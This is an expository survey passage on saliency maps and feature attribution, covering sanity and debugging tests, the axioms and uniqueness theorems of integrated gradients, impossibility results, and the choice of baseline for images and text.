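The plain sum and the version with thresholds both classify every clean input correctly. The plain sum responds to small changes at all five positions, so an attacker can combine such changes to flip the label. Training against these attacks favours the thresholds, which make the gradient zero at the empty positions.

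As with the attacks on photographs, the gradient is correct, but the fact that changing a feature would matter doesn't show that the network used it. Gradient times input would give the right answer in the example because the empty positions are zero. It isn't guaranteed to do so in BlockMNIST, where the square pattern is not zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for methods that satisfy completeness, even a score of zero doesn't imply that the output ignores the feature.

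### Bugs that maps reveal and users act on

Developers often want saliency maps to help them find out that something is wrong. In *Debugging Tests*, Adebayo and colleagues planted a false cue by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network was right 97 per cent of the time on the backgrounds alone. They compared each image's map with the map of its background alone, and the SSIM was between 0.78 and 0.98 for all the methods. They concluded that the maps can reveal this bug.

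The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. VarGrad had the highest score, 0.98, but its maps had an SSIM of only 0.075 with a simple mask that marked the background as important and the animal as unimportant. VarGrad's maps of Fashion MNIST pictures also had an SSIM of about 0.9 between networks trained on entirely different data, so a high value for this method means little. Zhou and colleagues add that a network trained on these photographs can classify them by either the background or the animal alone. If so, a map that also highlights the animal is not wrong.

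The 54 quality testers in the same study rated each classifier from 1 (definitely not ready for sale) to 5 (definitely ready). The median ratings were:

| Classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with false background cues | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most testers noticed that the maps of the classifier with false cues highlighted an unexpected part of the picture. They still didn't reject that classifier as firmly as the one trained on wrong labels, whose problem they could see from its wrong predictions. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same for the normal classifier and the one that relied on backgrounds.

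A background is also an easy cue to recognise. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who already suspects a particular artefact, such as a hospital's watermark, can test for it directly without a map. Maps would be most valuable for cues that nobody suspects, but a map shows only where a cue is. If a camera gave one species a slight colour cast, a network could classify birds by the cast, and a map that highlighted the bird would look normal.

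Saliency maps can also mislead when the input is unlike the network's training data. Adebayo and colleagues computed maps of clothing pictures with two networks, one trained on clothes and the other on ImageNet photographs. For the plain gradient, the two networks' maps had a rank correlation of zero but an SSIM of 0.57, so the ImageNet network's map can look much like the clothing network's to a viewer.

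### Finding the lesion and explaining the network

A radiologist who checks whether a heatmap covers a tumour is judging whether the map is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. If the network relied on a scanner's label, a map that correctly showed this would fail the check.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared saliency maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or no lesion. In the malignant example they show, every map made for a particular class highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse and would rank last by how neatly it outlines the lesion, but Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods in the occlusion tests.

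They also varied what replaced the covered patches. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations by gradients position by position instead of averaging the gradients first.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
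|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, darker than any scan | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White, brighter than any scan | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Patch masked inside the transformer | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When patches are replaced with black, all the methods do about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse. The values are close to one third, which a three-class network would average if it ignored the scan. Evidently a few extreme patches are enough to ruin the prediction, wherever they are. When patches are instead masked inside the transformer, which leaves them out of the computation without replacing them, the gap between Grad-CAM and a random order grows from 0.008 to 0.176.

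In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the same two methods lead with every replacement, and the differences between them are within the margin of error. The results support the claim that the replacement affects whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one, rather than the paper's broader conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The effect matters because someone who used only black patches could have concluded that none of the maps was faithful.

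The choice of class also matters. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes raised its area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Class-specific methods may therefore lead partly because they are given the class that the test measures. The study used one network with 57 per cent accuracy, tested it on 116 scans, and didn't include the plain gradient or integrated gradients.

### Where the tests disagree

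The verdicts on four common methods look like this. A dash means that the test did not include the method.

| Test | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights in the last layer | changes | depends on the similarity score | unchanged | changes |
| Remove and retrain, signed scores (Hooker and colleagues) | worse than random | worse than random | mostly worse than random | – |
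| Contrast between two networks (Yang and Kim) | weak | weak | weak | good |
| Pasted object against scenery (Yang and Kim) | good | weaker | weaker | good |
| Dog pattern with no effect (Yang and Kim) | good | poor | poor | good |

Grad-CAM has the best record, and it also did well in the breast MRI study. But its coarse maps suit tests with large objects, and Zhou's group found that it did not reliably concentrate on the altered region. The plain gradient gives few false alarms over pasted objects but highlights the empty block in BlockMNIST. These results are compatible, because the pasted dog never helps to identify the scene, whereas a digit in BlockMNIST could have been in the other block. Guided backpropagation does badly in nearly every row, but it beat the plain gradient in the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, which scores maps on how well they locate the main object.

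The methods also disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two explanations that differ this much cannot both be good guides to the same notion of importance, though each may be correct by its own definition, as in the small network with two inputs.

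Benchmark averages are of limited help to someone worried about a specific problem in their own network. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method against planted features before relying on it. A hospital that fears its network reads scanner labels can add such labels to its own scans, train a network that has to use them, and check whether the saliency map highlights them. If it doesn't, the hospital can't rely on a map without highlighted labels to show that its real network ignores them.

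## Integrated gradients and what its axioms guarantee

A saliency map may do badly on an occlusion test because of a flaw in the map, a flaw in the network, or the unnatural images that the test creates. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found no experiment that could distinguish these causes. They therefore proposed axioms, properties that any good attribution method should have, and designed integrated gradients to satisfy them.

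### An output that levels off

They motivated the method with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, a levelling off that researchers call saturation. At x = 2 the function is flat, so both the plain gradient and gradient times input are 0, even though x is the only input and setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

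Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the gradient over all values between 0 and 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of that path and 0 on the second half, so the average is 1/2:

attribution of x = (2 − 0) · 1/2 = 1

Guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network also give 0 at x = 2. The ReLU enters f with a minus sign, so the signal that reaches it is −1, and both methods delete negative signals. They therefore give 0 even at x = 0.5, where the output is still rising. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed the result at x = 2 to both methods blocking the signal at an inactive ReLU, but the deconvolutional rule does not depend on whether a unit was active.

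### The axioms

In the table, F and G are functions computed by networks, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and Aᵢ is the attribution of feature i.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a nonzero score | If xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all j ≠ i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ ≠ 0 |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | If ∂F/∂xᵢ = 0 everywhere, then Aᵢ = 0 |
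| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | If F = G everywhere, then A(F) = A(G) |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the change in output | Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′) |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of networks gets the weighted sum of their attributions | A(aF + bG) = a · A(F) + b · A(G) |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores | If swapping features i and j never changes F, xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ |

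Most of these axioms are easy to check for integrated gradients. Implementation invariance holds because derivatives depend only on the function the network computes. Attributions are linear in that function because differentiation and integration are both linear. A feature that the function doesn't depend on has a zero derivative everywhere, so its attribution is zero. If two interchangeable features have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they stay equal along the straight line between them, so their derivatives match and they receive equal attributions.

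Completeness takes a short proof. Let g(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output at a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input. The chain rule gives:

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ, taken at x′ + t(x − x′)

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 equals g(1) − g(0). Therefore:

F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dt = Σᵢ Aᵢ

Sensitivity follows from this. A feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so if only one feature differs, it receives the whole change in the output.

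Sundararajan and colleagues stated completeness for every function that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that these conditions are not enough. Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would assign a score of 0 to a rise of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input and that are differentiable at almost every point of the path.

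ReLU networks always meet the condition on the size of the change but can violate the one on the path. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If a network computes it as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and the software sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0, as most software does, the computed gradient is (0, 1) everywhere on this path. The attribution is therefore also (0, 1). It sums to the change in output, but the two inputs get different scores even though they are interchangeable and have equal values.

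### Two networks with one function

Implementation invariance separates integrated gradients from DeepLIFT, the one method that passed Sixt and colleagues' test of the later layers. Sundararajan and colleagues gave an example of two networks that produce the same output for every input:

network 1: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

network 2: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1) both produce 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both produce 0. DeepLIFT's basic rule replaces the derivative of each ReLU by the change in its output divided by the change in its input. The attributions for x₁ and x₂ are:

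| Method | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

Layer-wise relevance propagation also gives the two networks different attributions. Both methods use ratios of finite changes, for which the chain rule does not hold in general.

Implementation invariance complements the weight randomization test by requiring the map to stay the same when new weights leave the function unchanged. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both satisfy it. The axiom is a sensible requirement for explaining how the output depends on the input, but less so for explaining how the network computes that output, because it excludes any information about the hidden layers.

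### What the sum is good for

Completeness allows attributions to be read as shares of the network's score. For one molecule, in a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given protein, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of atoms with a bond between them contributed 46 per cent of the score and all other pairs −3 per cent. The exact values also helped them find a fault in a related network, where several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions despite having different neighbours. The architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of pairs, so it could not tell some of the atoms apart.

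Completeness is a weak requirement on its own. A method that divides F(x) − F(x′) equally among all the pixels satisfies it, along with linearity, symmetry, implementation invariance and sensitivity, and violates only the dummy axiom.

Once a map is rescaled, its attributions also no longer add up to the change in output. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the attribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives half that value in its linear example, so the attributions there add up to only half the change in output. Adebayo and colleagues compared only rescaled maps, so the error doesn't affect their results.

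None of the axioms requires similar inputs to have similar maps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, proved a guarantee for networks with a smooth gradient. If no derivative with respect to feature i exceeds M in size, the gradient changes by at most L times the change in the input, and the feature has a range of r, then:

change in Aᵢ ≤ (M + rL/2) · change in the input

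A network with ReLUs has no such L because its gradient jumps, and they showed that without one, small changes in the input can disproportionately affect the attributions. For example, a tiny change to the input reversed the map for the function 10 · |x₁ − x₂|.

### Dividing up a product

Anyone who wants to integrate gradients can choose a path other than the straight line. For a path γ from the baseline to the input, the attribution of feature i is:

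Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ · γ′ᵢ(t) dt, with the derivative taken at γ(t)

Apart from symmetry and sensitivity, which depend on the path, all of these path methods satisfy the axioms in the table. They can still disagree completely. Take F = x₁ · x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1):

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path (integrated gradients) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Raise x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
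| Raise x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output when that input alone goes to zero | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If x₁ rises first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0, and x₂ then gets credit for the entire increase. Lerma and Lucas observe that, for a path drawn in the unit square, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path and that of x₂ is the area above it.

Symmetry requires attributions of (1/2, 1/2) here, but removing either input alone lowers the output by the full 1. These two effects add up to 2, while completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1, so no method that satisfies completeness can give both effects correctly. The value 1/2 is a share of a joint result, and a reader who takes it for the effect of removing x₁ will underestimate that effect by half.

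### From cost sharing to a claim of uniqueness

Integrated gradients is older than deep networks. In economics, F can be the cost of a project and xᵢ the amount that participant i demands from it, and the problem is to divide the cost among the participants. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), Aumann and Shapley developed a rule under which all demands grow in proportion from zero to their final levels, and each participant pays, per unit, the marginal cost of their own demand averaged over that growth. This rule is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

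To show that their method was the natural choice, Sundararajan and colleagues turned to Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem from this literature. They cited it for the claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. They then argued that, among path methods, only the one that uses a straight line preserves symmetry.

Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that averages over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. The Shapley–Shubik method, on which SHAP relies, raises the features one at a time and averages over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the whole path, while Shapley–Shubik gives each input 1/2. They called the preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Their main objection to the Shapley–Shubik method was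 the amount of computation it requires, since an image with 10,000 pixels has 10,000! orders, whereas integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 gradient computations.

Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as a pixel gets brighter, and integrated gradients allows negative attributions. Without those assumptions, the axioms also allow paths that double back. In the product example, suppose the path first goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The attributions are then −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Each additional lap moves another 1 from x₁ to x₂, while the sum stays at 1.

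To exclude such paths, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. With this axiom, they recovered Friedman's result that the only methods left are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Their proof adds a steep linear function to F so that the sum never decreases, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and uses linearity to subtract the linear function's attributions.

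The new axiom is plausible, but paths that turn back can also be reasonable. When the input moves along a straight line, a hidden layer's activations may rise and fall, and Lundstrom and colleagues themselves attribute outputs to hidden units along such paths.

Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the symmetry argument. The axiom applies only to features that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so it does not constrain the path in other cases. They constructed a path that is straight when two features have equal values and curved when they don't. For the product x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 0.5), the straight path gives attributions of (0.25, 0.25) and the curved path gives about (0.23, 0.27), and both methods satisfy the axiom. Lerma and Lucas called the example artificial and saw no reason to abandon the straight path because of it.

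*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes a bent path to reduce noise in the map and proves that it preserves symmetry. But the path depends on the network as well as the input, so the method generally loses linearity.

### Repairing the uniqueness theorem

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that other sets of axioms do single out integrated gradients. One theorem keeps symmetry and adds affine scale invariance, which means that changing units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged. A suitable choice of units turns any baseline into all zeros and any input that differs from it into all ones, so the path must have the same shape for every input and baseline. When all the features run from 0 to 1, symmetry forces them to rise together, which makes the path a straight line.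 The theorem covers only methods that use a single path without turning back, so it does not apply to the Shapley–Shubik average.

Another of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorems applies to all attribution methods with a baseline, but it needs an axiom called proportionality. Under this axiom, if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution must be proportional to its value. This makes sense when investors pool their money, but they admit it looks less natural for a neural network.

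A third approach starts from how a method divides up products of powers. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each feature a share in proportion to its exponent:

share of xᵢ in x₁^m₁ · x₂^m₂ · … = mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

For x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ at the input (2, 2), integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output, while the Shapley–Shubik method gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider an equal split naive for such a function. Neither division shows that setting either input to zero removes the whole output. The rule of dividing credit in proportion to the exponents, together with a continuity condition, determines integrated gradients for every function that a Taylor series can represent.

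These repaired theorems are sound, and a user can learn from them what they commit to by accepting or rejecting integrated gradients. But the theorems are not evidence that its scores measure what the user wants to know. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn draw a similar conclusion and doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

### Questions that the attributions cannot answer

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (preprint 2022, PNAS 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied a user who wants to know how a model behaves near the current input. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise their score, or a hospital may ask whether its network responds to a watermark. The user sees only the attributions and has to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with this feature".

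Let the specificity be the probability that the user accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true, each for the worst model in the class. For every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 without looking at the model.

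The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the range of values that the user asks about, at least partly if it is a distribution. The class of models must also be rich enough to contain functions with any behaviour of interest near the input and straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linearity also has a narrower meaning here than in the 2017 axioms. It applies to models that add up a separate function fⱼ of each feature, and requires that feature j get the same attribution as it would for fⱼ alone. Combined with completeness, this leaves no freedom:

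Aⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ)

The attribution therefore depends on the function's values at two points and on nothing in between. The proof exploits this by constructing functions that share those two values but behave differently near the input. Here are three of them, with the baseline 0 and the input 1:

| Function | Attribution | Plain gradient | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | output rises |
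| 11x/9 up to x = 0.9, then 2 − x | 1 | −1 | output falls |
| 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

A user who sees an attribution of 1 must respond in the same way to all three functions. If they answer "falls" with probability p, they are right with probability 1 − p for the first function and p for the second, and these probabilities add up to 1.

The third function levels off, like the example Sundararajan and colleagues used against the plain gradient. Its gradient of 0 correctly describes the effect of a small change in x but fails to account for the output's difference from the baseline. Integrated gradients accounts for that difference but doesn't describe the effect of a small change. The saturation example therefore shows that the two methods measure different things, not that one is better.

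Because a worst-case theorem doesn't prove that ordinary networks behave this badly, Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the functions a · xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They stated that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for a broad range of baselines. The proof in the preprint requires the baseline values to average zero, but the statement omits this condition. For n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, which the statement covers, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2 and the derivative is 2a − 1. Their signs differ only when a is between 0.5 and 0.56, about 2 per cent of the time.

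Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They then checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the effect and whether the effect was large. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images. The image result matters less for how people usually read saliency maps, because they look at regions and the experiment changed single pixels.

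The theorem shows that one cannot in general infer a model's behaviour near an input from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is too strong because integrated gradients satisfies both properties.

For a model that adds up separate effects, a feature's attribution is exactly the change in output when the feature goes to its baseline value. For a linear model, it also gives the right direction for every change. The plain gradient predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a network responds to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark, with more than 90 per cent sensitivity and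 no false alarms, provided that the network's output cannot change too steeply. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary separately. A hospital that only wants to know what happens when the whole watermark fades can vary just its brightness, which needs far fewer runs.

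## The choice of baseline in integrated gradients

The attributions from integrated gradients add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the difference being explained. Suppose a linear model has two pixels with weights (1, 1), and the input is (0, 1), where 0 is black and 1 is white. With a black baseline, (0, 0), the attributions are (0, 1), which account for the output being 1 higher than for a black image. With a white baseline, (1, 1), the attributions are (−1, 0), which account for the output being 1 lower than for a white image. Both maps are correct, but the first gives all the importance to the white pixel and the second gives it all to the black one.

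A pixel that equals the baseline always gets a score of zero, even if it is part of the object. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show a photograph that a classifier confidently labels as a killer whale. The map with a black baseline leaves out the black parts of the whale. They also imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk partly from blood sugar. A level of 0 would be fatal, but it would get no importance with a baseline of zeros.

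Integrated gradients intentionally gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, since an absent feature shouldn't get any credit. But the same value can mean absence in one case and a real measurement in another. Sturmfels and colleagues give an example with MNIST digits in which the brightness of the top left corner is 255 · y/9, where y is the digit. The network relied heavily on this corner. In an image of a zero the corner is black, so integrated gradients with a black baseline gives it no credit, even though its blackness identifies the digit.

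### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned the dependence on a baseline into a test. They add the same vector m to every input and subtract w · m from the added constant of each unit in the first layer:

w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

Every activation, output and gradient stays the same, so they argue that the map should stay the same too. Here is the test on a linear model, with a shift of 1 for each feature:

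| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Function | 2x₁ − x₂ | 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2, −1) | (4, −2) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a fully connected MNIST network, with pixel values from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 0 in the other. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps in both versions, but the maps changed for gradient times input and for integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. In the second version 0 is white, the colour of the strokes, so a baseline of zeros gives the fully white parts of the digit a score of zero.

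Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value moves along with the shift. Kindermans and colleagues then broke this version as well, by adding a checkerboard instead of a constant grey. They also drew a cat and worked out the shift that would make it appear in the map of gradient times input:

mᵢ = (desired score of pixel i) / (gradient at pixel i) − xᵢ

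They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients, with either baseline, then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. PatternAttribution passed all of these tests because it takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift doesn't change. But PatternAttribution and guided backpropagation both failed Sixt and colleagues' test of the later layers, so passing the shift test doesn't show that a map explains the choice of class.

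The obvious reply is that the baseline should be shifted too. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, calls it unfair to move the input and leave the baseline of zeros where it was. The algebra supports this. If the new network computes f₂(z) = f₁(z − m), then for every point on the shifted path:

gradient of f₂ at x′ + m + t(x − x′) = gradient of f₁ at x′ + t(x − x′)

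The difference between input and baseline is also unchanged, so the attributions are exactly equal, as in the last row of the table. The original network gives the scores (4, −2) when the baseline is (−1, −1), which becomes (0, 0) after the shift, so those scores weren't an error either.

This argument works for any m, including the checkerboard and the cat. Tan, however, reports that shifting the baseline restored the map after a uniform shift but not after a cross-shaped one. One possible cause is a convolutional first layer, where each filter adds the same constant at every position, so it can't cancel a shift that varies across the image. In that case the function has changed, so the map should change too.

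The reply shows that integrated gradients is not inconsistent, but it relies on the user knowing which input represents absence in a given encoding. Tan's MNIST images have values from −0.42 to 2.82, a common normalisation, so black is −0.42 and a baseline of zeros is dark grey, at about 13 per cent of full brightness. Two people who run the same classifier with different encodings will get different maps even if both leave the baseline at zero. A cat in the map of a digit is obviously wrong, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that the same fault would be harder to spot in audio or text.

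Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the black image as the natural reference, much as the road is the natural reference for a car's speed. They concede that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, and they subtract those outputs as the starting level. Their argument assumes that pixel values have an implicit zero. The shift test is a problem for this assumption because the network that takes pixel values from −1 to 0 works just as well, and in that range zero is white.

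### What each baseline assumes

Every alternative to black replaces one assumption about missing information with another. The last column applies each baseline to the model with weights (1, 1) and the input (0, 1):

| Baseline | What an absent pixel looks like | Weakness | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Ignores black parts of the object | (0, 1) |
| Farthest image | Black or white, whichever differs more from the pixel | Contains the object's outline | (−1, 1) |
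| Blurred copy | The average of its surroundings | Underrates pixels that resemble their neighbours | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Uniform noise, averaged over many draws | Any brightness, regardless of its neighbours | Noise can create features of its own | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Training images with the average (0.2, 0.6) | Whatever usually appears at that position | Needs many samples | (−0.2, 0.4) |

Using the image farthest from the input as the baseline makes every pixel differ greatly from it, which removes the blind spot for pixels that match the baseline. But this image is close to a photographic negative of the input, so it represents missing information poorly. In the example, the model's output is 1 for both the input and the baseline, so the two attributions account for a difference of zero.

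Sturmfels and colleagues also tried baselines drawn from Gaussian noise centred on the image, which makes the calculation resemble SmoothGrad applied to gradient times input. The drawback is that these baselines average out to the input, so in a linear model every pixel's average attribution is zero, whatever its weight. In a real network, the average map reflects only how the function curves around the image, apart from the effect of keeping pixel values within their valid range.

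Averaging over training images is the idea behind expected gradients, a method that Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. Each sample takes a random training image x′ and a random position t between 0 and 1 on the line from x′ to x:

attribution of xᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The expected gradients scores add up to the output for x minus the average output over the training images. Using the average image as the baseline can give a different result. Suppose the output is S = x², the training values are −1 and 1 equally often, and the input is 0. The average training value is also 0, so using it as the baseline gives an attribution of 0. Expected gradients gives −1, because the output is 0 at the input and 1 at both training values.

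In a linear model, though, the two are the same, and a feature at its average value still scores zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a person of average height and weight.

Expected gradients also needs more computation. Sturmfels and colleagues found that its scores needed more samples than those of integrated gradients to add up to the right total. Erion and colleagues had designed it for a different use, training networks to have smooth or sparse maps, where one sample per step is enough because the errors average out over many steps. When *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) used 32 reference samples to get better results, training took about 130 times as long as with a method that needs only one gradient.

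*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticises expected gradients for often overrating irrelevant background. This is plausible, since nearly every background pixel differs from the pixel at the same position in a random photograph, so any stray gradient there is multiplied by a nonzero difference. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) still averages over baselines but weights each one by a fitness score, so the user has to decide what makes a baseline fit.

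### Bending the path instead

In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) integrate gradients along a different path, starting from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpening it step by step. At each step, their method, Blur integrated gradients, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel, then sums these products over all steps.

Their main argument is that blurring never creates a new bright or dark spot, so any feature that emerges as the image sharpens was in the original. A path that starts from random noise can add features that were not. In a photograph of a starfish, integrated gradients with a noise baseline highlighted places outside the animal. A fade from black creates no new spots either, but it suppresses dark features.

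In another photograph, the classifier correctly labelled a container as eggnog. Blur integrated gradients highlighted the packaging label, while Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues found that the classifier called similar containers without the label water jugs, which is decent evidence that the label mattered. Blur integrated gradients can also show how much detail a prediction needs. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution built up as the blur width fell from 6 to 3 pixels, while the image was still quite blurred, whereas for a Maltese dog it built up between 3 pixels and 0.

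Xu and colleagues overstate their method when they say it eliminates the baseline. The user still has to choose the maximum blur, and the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the original image and the most blurred one. The method also still has a blind spot, which now affects pixels in the middle of evenly coloured areas. These pixels don't change until the blur reaches the edges of the area, so they get no score for the steps with less blur.

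*Guided Integrated Gradients* keeps the baseline but changes the order in which pixels change from their baseline values to their values in the image. At each step, the method changes only the pixels with the smallest derivatives, for example the lowest 10 per cent. This avoids some of the steep gradients that make maps noisy, but a pixel whose value in the image equals its baseline value never changes and still scores zero.

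*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) allows a comparison between changing the path and changing the baseline. It scores maps of 500 ImageNet photographs by DiffID, which rewards a map if restoring its top pixels raises the output quickly and deleting them lowers it quickly:

| Method | Baseline of zeros | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
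| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The straight path scores worst by a wide margin when the baseline is all zeros. Replacing that baseline with a blurred copy of the input raises its score by 0.148, more than the 0.098 gained by switching to the guided path. Each method also has a different best baseline, so a comparison of paths that uses only one baseline can mostly reflect how well that baseline suits each path. The new spectral method depends least on the choice of baseline by this score.

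### Baselines for text

A language model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, so a baseline for text is a set of vectors. Common choices are all zeros, the embedding of the padding token that fills up short texts, and the embedding of the mask token that some models learn to replace with a word. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses zeros to find which words lead two Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses the padding embedding to find the important parts of a model's reasoning.

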